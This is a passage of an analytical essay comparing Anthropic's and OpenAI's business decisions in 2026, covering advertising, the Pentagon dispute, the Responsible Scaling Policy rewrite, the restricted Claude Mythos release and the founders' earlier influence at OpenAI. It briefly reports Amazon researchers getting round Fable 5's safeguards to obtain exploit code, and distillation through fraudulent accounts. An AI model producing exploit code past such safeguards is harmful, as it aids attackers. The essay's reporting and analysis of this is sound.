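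## What Anthropic accepted and refused in order to sell

The need for money may explain why Anthropic sold so much, but its founders still had to decide whom to sell to, for what uses and under what conditions. The different-terms hypothesis is about those decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to put advertising in Claude, and three weeks later it refused a demand from the Pentagon. OpenAI did the opposite in both cases. The Pentagon refusal is much better evidence of what Anthropic's founders want, because it cost the company far more than refusing advertising did.

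A refusal is more informative the more the company expected to lose by it, after subtracting whatever it hoped to gain, such as a better reputation. If it expected to lose nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it objected to what it turned down or just had no use for it. An acceptance is more informative the more easily the company could have done without what it agreed to.

### Businesses and developers

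Comparisons of Anthropic and OpenAI often begin with their customers. Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think*, a statement from February 4, 2026, that it focused on businesses and developers and earned its revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. OpenAI is best known for a chatbot that most people use without paying.

This difference probably owes more to luck and timing than to principle. OpenAI also began by selling to developers, and it became a consumer company only because ChatGPT did far better than its staff expected. Anthropic offered consumers a chatbot within months of opening its API, but most of them already had one, and businesses were the customers a latecomer could still win. Anthropic seems to have given up little or nothing by concentrating on businesses after 2023, so its choice of customers is weak evidence for the different-terms hypothesis.

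### Advertising

OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT when Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat*, advertisers in the test paid based on how often people saw their ads.

Anthropic's main argument against advertising was about incentives. If a user mentioned that he slept badly, an assistant without advertisers would go through the likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell him. He might not be able to tell which motive lay behind its advice. Anthropic thought even ads kept separate from the answers would do harm, because they would reward the company for keeping people in the chat longer, when the most useful conversation might be short. It also expected advertising to spread once revenue targets depended on it.

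These are good reasons, but acting on them cost Anthropic very little. The table uses invented figures to compare a company that sells mainly to businesses with one that has mostly free users. In this example, advertising brings in $10 a year for each free user.

| Illustrative figures | Business seller | Consumer company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue without ads | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Free users | 50 million | 900 million |
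| Possible revenue from ads | $0.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Increase in revenue | 1% | 45% |

A company that sells to businesses might even gain by refusing ads. Companies whose employees paste confidential work into a chatbot have reason to prefer one without advertisers, and Anthropic used its promise not to run ads to attract customers. It ran four Super Bowl commercials with the message that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude. Harvey reports that Altman called them "clearly dishonest".

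Anthropic also said that if it ever needed to revisit the decision, it would be open about its reasons. It had not revisited the decision by October 2026, when its prospectus included no advertising business, according to Rijo. He adds that Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power, run two of the biggest advertising businesses in the world. Both are also investors in Anthropic, so its founders evidently don't object to taking investment from companies that make money from advertising.

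### The Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to sell to the military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), whose account follows the court's opinion, says Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

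In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon hours later. Goldman (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that OpenAI had already removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024. Amodei told his employees in a memo that OpenAI's messaging about its deal was "safety theater". That suggests OpenAI had presented the deal as careful, so the two companies may have been closer in the uses they wanted to allow than Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's signature imply.

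Losing the contract itself cost Anthropic little, since at its early 2026 pace it took in $200 million about every four days, but the government's next steps cost it much more. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended,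 and that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all.

The estimate of billions in losses is Anthropic's own, and the company has an incentive to make its losses look large because it is suing the government. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's run rate had risen 36 percent in two weeks, helped by demand for its coding models. But Anthropic could still have lost billions that it would otherwise have earned.

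It is also possible that Amodei expected to lose only the contract, in which case the refusal on February 26 took less resolve than it now seems. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence, because by the summer its leaders knew roughly what the two prohibitions were costing them and still hadn't dropped them. Hegseth declined to reconsider in June. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again.

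Whether Anthropic could have avoided these losses by signing depends partly on why the government acted, and the judges disagreed about that. The majority in Washington held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, which would mean that Anthropic incurred the losses by insisting on the two prohibitions. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had struck down a parallel designation under a different law in August, finding that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. If she is right, signing might not have prevented all of the losses. I find the majority's explanation somewhat more plausible, since the designation came days after the refusal and Anthropic had been outspoken about AI safety for years. But Lin's ruling is a reason not to treat all of the losses as Anthropic's choice.

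The 2026 dispute also fits Amodei's reported anger in 2017 at Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments that included Russia and China. He objected to the buyers in 2017 and to two of the uses in 2026, but both times he was willing to forgo government money over the terms of a sale. That makes it more likely that he and his co-founders would have fought over such terms if they had stayed at OpenAI.

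However, the prohibitions Anthropic's founders were defending were narrow, and would disappoint anyone who hoped the founders would keep AI out of war. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Claude, inside a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, to help identify and prioritize targets in Iran.

### Release conditions

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times by July 2026. An earlier version allowed the company to release a model whose abilities were well below certain danger thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place before releasing it, whatever its rivals were doing.

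Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei. In the current version, the company separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if the others show it too. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

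Anthropic gave up a promise about its own conduct and, within two days, refused to give up two conditions on its customer's conduct. Both admirers and critics of the company can therefore find support for their views in the same week.

Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic says it will keep strong protections on any model that could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It promises to delay development and release if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe,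 or until it no longer had a significant lead.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the original idea with the AI evaluator METR, says that one goal was to create a "forcing function". If a company has declared that it can't safely train a certain model without certain protections, its staff have a pressing reason to build them. That reason is weaker if the promise depends on what rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment by the research organization GovAI, nevertheless concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

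I think GovAI is right about honesty, but the timing of the rewrite counts against the founders. Anthropic feared that careful developers would pause while others raced ahead, but it admitted that this had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become ruinous. Goldman notes that OpenAI has also loosened its safety commitments under competition, and nothing in the rewrite suggests that the founders would have held OpenAI to stricter conditions once rivals were close.

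Anthropic's product decisions are better evidence than its written policy. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had helped safety and hurt the business (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei said that Claude's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it kept Claude Mythos from general sale for about four months while it built better safeguards against hacking. If rivals really do use Claude's refusals to win customers, then the safeguards regularly lose Anthropic business, which isn't true of its ban on advertising.

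Amodei chose the list himself, and he was defending his company's reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. Some of the decisions also benefited Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. When a few hundred researchers can decide who has the best model, a strict safeguard that attracts some of them may pay for itself.

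Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, eleven days after its shares began trading, so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts and what competitors release in the meantime.

### Where the two companies made the same choices

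The founders have also accepted a great deal that OpenAI accepted, and some of it they could have refused quite cheaply.

Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on large technology companies for capital and computing power. Refusing would probably have meant giving up frontier models, so the deals show little beyond the founders' wish to build such models. The terms reveal a bit more. Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners. It also buys computing power from three competing companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them has the position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. But by the time Anthropic needed that much computing power, several cloud companies were eager to supply it, whereas OpenAI had fewer offers when it turned to Microsoft in 2019.

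Anthropic could more easily have refused to train on customers' conversations. In August 2025 it changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats unless they opted out, as OpenAI already did with ChatGPT. Anthropic had managed without most of this data for more than two years, and it continued to exempt business customers, so it could presumably have gone on without it. When it rejected advertising six months later, it said that it didn't want to sell users' attention or data to advertisers, but it evidently saw training its own models on that data as different.

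According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about the company, Anthropic also put clauses in severance agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing it, and concealed those clauses. It dropped them only after people had attacked OpenAI for doing the same. This is among the hardest things in the founders' record to excuse by pointing to competition. A company that can spend billions on chips can withstand complaints from former employees, and founders who had left OpenAI partly over its leaders' honesty had a particular reason to allow them. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to impose such clauses in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

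The founders went further than OpenAI by taking their company public first. They could have delayed the listing, but their computing contracts were so large that they would probably have had to raise more money another way. The trust that can choose most of Anthropic's directors should make it easier to resist shareholders, but that protection is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

In October, Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had compiled nine complaints. They included $500 billion of computing deals, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and massive spending on using AI to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business, said that Anthropic could have better handled mistakes in its dealings with Congress, and defended the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. The first answer suggests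 that he sees little difference between Anthropic and an ordinary AI company in how much to build and how fast, and little need for one.

### Style or substance

Karen Hao concluded in *Empire of AI* that Anthropic differs from OpenAI in style but not in substance. She is right if substance means training the largest possible models, raising whatever money that takes and trying to stay ahead of everyone else. The pseudonymous critic CA23 takes a similar view of the company's direction in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), arguing that its "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then pause to spend its lead on safety research.

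The best reply to Hao is the Pentagon dispute, which began after her book came out. In the same week, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon and Anthropic refused, losing a good deal of business. The conditions in that contract make a substantive difference to anyone who might be a target of mass surveillance. CA23 also concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and considers Anthropic's models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's.

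Hao could answer that Claude still helped to choose targets in Iran, and that Anthropic contested only two clauses of the contract and accepted the rest. Both points are true, and they weaken the reply to Hao but don't defeat it. The founders differ from OpenAI's leaders in what they will let customers do, and much less in what they will build. Hao is roughly right about the pace of the industry but wrong about some of the ways its products are used.

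### What could have carried over to OpenAI

The ban on advertising would have been the hardest of these differences to bring to OpenAI. OpenAI has to fund ChatGPT's free use somehow, and Anthropic never had to cover free use on that scale. Anthropic's objections to ads would have applied at least as strongly to ChatGPT, since people tell it about their health and marriages too. But the founders have never had to give up a large part of their revenue to act on those objections. At OpenAI, they might have kept ads out for a year or two, or limited free use instead of running ads. We can't infer from Claude's lack of ads that they would have kept ads out of ChatGPT permanently.

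The founders' preference for business customers would have carried over to OpenAI only if it had never launched ChatGPT, or had launched it as a paid product. Once the free chatbot had become so popular, they would have closed it to the public only if they objected to consumer products much more strongly than they ever have.

Limits on military use could have carried over to OpenAI more easily, because they don't depend on who a company's other customers are. OpenAI had an explicit ban on military and warfare uses until 2024, so the founders would only have had to defend part of an existing rule. The Pentagon would presumably have made the same demand in 2026. Karen Henderson, the judge who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. With the founders on its staff, OpenAI might have refused,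 though Altman and Microsoft might have objected to losing that much business.

The founders could also have brought stricter safeguards to OpenAI, where ChatGPT would have applied them to far more people than Claude ever did. Filters on pathogens would have annoyed some biologists but lost the company little business, since most consumers never ask about the subject. Filters on more common subjects, such as sex or self-harm, would have annoyed many more customers, and Anthropic's experience selling to businesses is a poor guide to how long the founders would have tolerated that.

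## Whether a company chasing rivals shows what it would do in the lead

When Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, ChatGPT had already been out for more than three months. OpenAI, by contrast, had no competitor selling anything like GPT-3 in June 2020, and still had no serious public rival when it released ChatGPT. Anthropic's sales in its first years therefore show how its founders behave when they are behind, but at OpenAI they would have been in the lead.

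The most serious objection to drawing conclusions about OpenAI from Anthropic's record is that Anthropic was chasing rivals. On this view, Anthropic did sell as fast as it could, but that is weak evidence of how its founders would have run OpenAI, because a company loses far less by waiting when its customers have nowhere else to go.

### What a month of waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A company has finished an AI system and can either release it or keep testing it. Each month of extra testing is worth 2 to the company, in whatever units it uses to weigh safety against money. Before any rival has launched, each month of delay costs the company 1 in lost income. Once a rival has launched, each month costs 5, because customers sign up with the rival and may never come back.

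With a six-month lead, this careful company gains 1 for each of the first six months it waits and loses 3 for each month after that, so it does best to wait six months. If a rival has already launched, it loses 3 for every month it waits, so it does best to release at once. An eager company, which values a month of testing at only 0.5, loses by waiting even when it has the market to itself, so it never delays.

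| Illustrative net value of waiting | 0 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, six-month lead | 0 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Careful company, no lead | 0 | −9 | −18 | −27 |
| Eager company, six-month lead | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −16.5 |
| Eager company, no lead | 0 | −13.5 | −27 | −40.5 |

Both companies release immediately when they are behind, so seeing them do it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1). When they are ahead, one waits six months and the other still releases immediately. A quick release by a follower shows only that it values a month of testing at less than 5, while a quick release by a leader shows that it values one at less than 1.

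A rival's launch can also make waiting less valuable. Amodei has said that Anthropic kept the first Claude inside the company in 2022 for fear of starting a race. Once ChatGPT had started one, waiting couldn't prevent it, so the founders lost much of their reason to wait just as waiting became expensive. We would therefore expect them to release Claude, as they did in March 2023, whether that fear was sincere or made up.

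However, a company partly chooses whether to be a follower under pressure. Anthropic was behind in 2023 partly because it had waited, but it then asked investors for billions of dollars to get ahead. Founders who cared most about having time to test could have built a smaller company that lost less from each month of delay, though they would have had to give up working on the best models. The example also treats every month of testing as equally useful, but the first month probably finds more problems than the sixth. If the first month were worth 4, the second 2 and the third only 0.8, a careful leader would stop after two months, however long its lead.

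### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is a better test, because by then it was in or near the lead. In an interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company was "very far ahead right now on model quality". He also said it now had the most revenue and the highest valuation of any AI company, and that he had expected this for some time from its growth curve.

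By November the lead looked narrower, even in Anthropic's own comparison. On a difficult programming test, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best general model, 42.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.1 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of routine business tasks, Gemini beat Fable, 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent.

OpenAI had the market to itself in 2020, but Anthropic had close rivals in 2026. A customer who didn't want to wait for Anthropic's next model could buy one nearly as good from OpenAI or Google. In the worked example's terms, a month of delay probably cost Anthropic more than 1 and less than 5. If it cost 3, even the careful company would have released at once, so any voluntary delay in 2026 is quite strong evidence of caution, unless something else had lowered the cost of waiting.

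### The release of Claude Mythos

The public found out about Claude Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026) reported on March 26, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, which was larger than any Claude model on sale. Anthropic had finished training it, believed it was far ahead of every other model at hacking, and planned to release it first to a small group of users.

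On April 7 the company announced that it would give the model, now named Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix security flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to sell models of the same class to everyone eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

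Seven weeks later, the plan was much more definite. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported on May 28 that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations. It said in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public.

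Anthropic probably accepted a cruder solution rather than solving the problem in a week. On June 2 it had said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but not very precise. Its classifiers passed requests that looked like hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, for vetted partners only.

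Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a commercial model.

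The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

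Anthropic voluntarily waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable, or nearly eleven if we count from the leak, when training had already finished. Amodei later put the delay at about four months, which is right only if he counted from February, or from early March with the shutdown included. The shutdown shouldn't count as restraint, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling.

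### Why Anthropic held it back

Some people with no obvious stake in Anthropic's success found its explanation convincing. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The results support his view, since Anthropic's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and a criminal with the same model could have found many of them. In the Bloomberg program *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Amodei said that some of the first companies to try Mythos called it a "super weapon" and asked Anthropic not to release it. His account is secondhand, and he had chosen those companies.

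Anthropic's conduct after the delay is better evidence of caution. It required business customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it could look for attacks, a condition many companies dislike. It also accepted that the safeguards would refuse or divert a good deal of legitimate work. If Anthropic had only wanted people to think its model was dangerous, it would have had little reason to keep annoying customers once the model was on sale.

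A shortage of computing power is the strongest rival explanation. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that Anthropic was already short of chips for the models it was selling, so each chip it used to run Mythos for one customer would be unavailable to another. The leaked draft supports this. The Decoder quotes it as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and saying Anthropic was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release.

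Amodei's figures also point to a shortage. He said Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue more than tripled. If computing needs rose in line with revenue, Anthropic needed roughly 1.7 times its planned capacity by the end of March, just before it announced that few people would get Mythos. By June it could run such a model more cheaply. Once Glasswing partners' free credits ran out, it charged them $25 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to Mythos Preview, but it charged only $10 for Fable.

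Yet Anthropic was still short of chips when it released Fable. It planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. It could have done something similar in April by selling Mythos at the higher price to any business that would pay. The shortage is a good explanation for why subscribers on $20 a month didn't get Mythos, but a weaker one for why Anthropic turned away companies that would have paid for every request.

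Stratechery suggests another commercial motive, stopping competitors from copying the model. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Limiting Mythos to known partners made distillation much harder, and Fable's classifiers screen for it as well as for hacking. So some of the safeguards Anthropic built before the wider release also protected its prices.

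Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks the whole episode was publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he calls it "scare, hype, release" and notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the scare. But its sales had jumped even more. In February, investors valued the company at $380 billion, about 27 times its run rate of $14 billion. In May, they valued it at $965 billion, about 21 times its run rate of $47 billion. Customers were paying for models already on sale, so the higher valuation can be explained without a scare about Mythos.

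Marcus also points out that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would hold back GPT-2. He thinks this shows that they have used the same trick for seven years. It could equally show that they have been worried all that time and acted on the worry when OpenAI was in the lead. But OpenAI had no products in 2019, so it lost almost nothing by holding back GPT-2, and even the eager company in the worked example would wait if it had nothing to lose.

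Government pressure explains the shutdown in June but probably not the decision in April. Anthropic told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that it had briefed senior officials before announcing Glasswing, but that isn't evidence that they asked for the restrictions. Since June, however, Anthropic has promised that before widely releasing any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let officials test it. As a result, outsiders may not know whether Anthropic or the government wanted its later delays, including the pause in new releases that it announced at the end of November.

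Anthropic probably chose who got Mythos in April out of fear of hacking. But it was short of chips and couldn't have served many customers anyway, so limiting access lost it much less revenue than it seems. Amodei says in the June interview that an earlier release would have helped Anthropic commercially. He is probably right, but it would have helped less than the demand for Mythos suggests.

### Nine weeks and six months

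Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude in 2022 by roughly six months. The company voluntarily delayed Mythos for about a third as long, although by then it was much richer and closer to the lead.

The shorter delay may still have cost more. Anthropic had no sales to lose in 2022, but in May 2026 its sales were running at about $3.9 billion a month. If, for illustration, a general release of Mythos would have raised sales by 10 percent, the nine-week delay cost about $800 million, more than Anthropic had raised in total when it held back the first Claude. The true figure could be far lower, since the company might not have had the chips to serve the extra customers.

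How each delay ended is better evidence about the founders than its length or cost. In 2022 they waited until a rival launched, but in 2026 they released Fable while they still believed they had a lead. A week before that release, Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

The careful company in the worked example would have used much more of that time. Anthropic instead moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of people working on Fable's safeguards. That was responsible, but it also brought the release forward. The founders seem to have treated the delay as the time they needed to finish a particular job. This makes sense if testing has diminishing returns, and it suggests that they don't delay a release just because they have a lead.

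Mythos was also the release that the founders handled most cautiously, so it shouldn't be the only evidence of how they behave in the lead. In February, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in working software, though far less well than Mythos. It released Opus 4.8 on May 28, while Mythos was still restricted.

But part of the restriction remained in place. In November, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists, while it sold Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone. This matches the different-terms hypothesis, which predicts that the public gets the product fairly soon but without some of its abilities.

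If the founders had stayed at OpenAI and delayed ChatGPT by the same nine weeks, it would have come out on February 1, 2023. But ChatGPT couldn't break into computers, so their main reason for holding back Mythos would hardly have applied. They would have needed another reason to wait, such as fear of starting a race.

### Commercial pressure in 2026 and in 2021

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work, which he thought exceeded other companies', made things harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him calling the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible".

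Anthropic had raised $30 billion the week before, so it was in little danger of closing. Amodei then said that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. Anthropic's leaders had chosen to plan for such growth, and investors had funded it. But a company that has ordered chips for ten times its current business is in real trouble if the business only doubles, and its leaders feel that pressure even if they brought it on themselves.

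Amodei's remark is also convenient for him, because it excuses decisions his critics dislike. But if he is right, the objection to using Anthropic's growth as evidence is stronger. The company's speed in 2025 and 2026 would then show how the founders act under intense pressure, and would predict their conduct at OpenAI only if the pressure there was similar.

Commercial pressure on OpenAI in 2021 was mostly weaker than on Anthropic in 2026. GPT-3 was still a small business, and OpenAI had no investors counting on tenfold growth. Developers who used GPT-3 had few good alternatives, so OpenAI could have made them wait without losing many of them. But OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could risk disappointing any one of its backers. OpenAI's leaders therefore had less reason to hurry for customers, but perhaps more reason to show their main backer a product.

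They were also worried about Google, which had far more money than OpenAI, a large staff of AI researchers and its own conversational model, LaMDA. Nobody at OpenAI could be sure that Google wouldn't release LaMDA. The same kind of fear had already made it hard to delay the GPT-3 paper by even a few months, which suggests that a company can feel it has no time even when it is in the lead.

The worked example can include this fear. Let p be the chance that a rival will have launched by a given month. Waiting through that month then costs 5 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

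expected cost = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

The careful company, which values a month of testing at 2, should wait only if p is below 25 percent. At 10 percent it expects to lose 1.4 by waiting, so it waits. At 40 percent it expects to lose 2.6, so it releases at once, as the eager company would. If OpenAI's leaders thought in 2022 that Google was quite likely to launch soon, their quick release of ChatGPT doesn't show that they cared little about testing. Founders who valued testing more might have done the same.

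So leading and following differ less than it first appears. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a possible rival is less alarming than one that is already signing up customers. Google opened its chatbot to the public only in March 2023, in response to ChatGPT.

Anthropic's founders faced the same uncertainty in the summer of 2022. They knew what OpenAI could build, and they had less money than OpenAI or Google to fall back on if either launched first. They kept Claude inside the company anyway. Either they thought a rival launch was unlikely, or they were more willing to risk launching second than OpenAI's leaders were that November.

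## Whether the founders could have changed OpenAI's course

When Anthropic's founders decided not to release Claude in 2022, nobody above them could order a launch. Dario and Daniela Amodei were vice presidents at OpenAI, where Sam Altman could have ordered one, so they could have delayed ChatGPT only by persuading him, obstructing him or appealing to the board. They would have slowed OpenAI only if one of these had worked. Any inference from Anthropic's record also depends on the founders having wanted much the same things in 2020 as they did later.

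### A vice president's power

At Anthropic, Dario Amodei can postpone a product by refusing to approve it, and a colleague who disagrees has to persuade him. At OpenAI, he had to persuade Altman, who dealt with the investors and could overrule him on products. Amodei could assign researchers and influence which models they trained.

Altman answered to other people too, at least on paper. When OpenAI set up a company for investors in 2019, it left control with the board of the original nonprofit, according to Fortune (2023). Altman had also privately promised to resign if Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever both thought it necessary, an arrangement that gave Anthropic's future founders no say. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revealed the promise in April 2026. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprints long passages of the investigation in *OpenAI #16*. Brockman told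 the magazine that the arrangement was informal and that Altman had offered it himself.

Farrow and Marantz worked partly from more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Notes taken at the time are better evidence than memories, but Amodei wrote them about a man he had come to distrust and now competes with. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos by Amodei and Sutskever as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Altman disputes some of the incidents and says he doesn't remember others. Mowshowitz, who is no admirer of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious.

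### The merger clause

OpenAI's charter included a "merge-and-assist" clause. If another project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI might stop competing with it and help it instead. The clause was meant to prevent a last-minute race in which both sides skipped safety work.

During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to preserve it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

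If Amodei's account is right, he won the argument but didn't get what he wanted, because other people wrote the contract. As a vice president he could complain, but he couldn't tell the lawyers to remove the provision or refuse to sign, as a chief executive could have. By June there was also little time left to renegotiate.

The episode is good evidence about power but not much about product launches, because the clause concerned what OpenAI would do near the end of the race to AGI. Keeping it wouldn't have delayed the API. Microsoft was investing $1 billion, and few investors would want the company they had just funded to be free to join a rival, so Altman may have had to choose between the clause and the money.

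Amodei's own plans weakened his position. He wanted to train GPT-3 on thousands of chips at once, and Microsoft was going to supply them. He could threaten to oppose the deal, but he needed it nearly as much as Altman did.

Relations then got worse. Some months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman summoned him and Daniela and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said this. Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. He told the New Yorker that this wasn't quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior". On either version, the chief executive was treating two of his vice presidents as opponents by 2020 or so, which put them in a poor position to ask for a delay.

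### The countries plan

Staff had more success in 2017 opposing Brockman's idea of raising money by playing governments off against one another. This seems to be the proposal that, in Hagey's account, made Amodei consider quitting. It became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, a future Anthropic founder, said the aim was to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would feel it had to pay because the others might. Page Hedley, an ethics adviser, had instead suggested an international body for cooperation on AI safety, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*.

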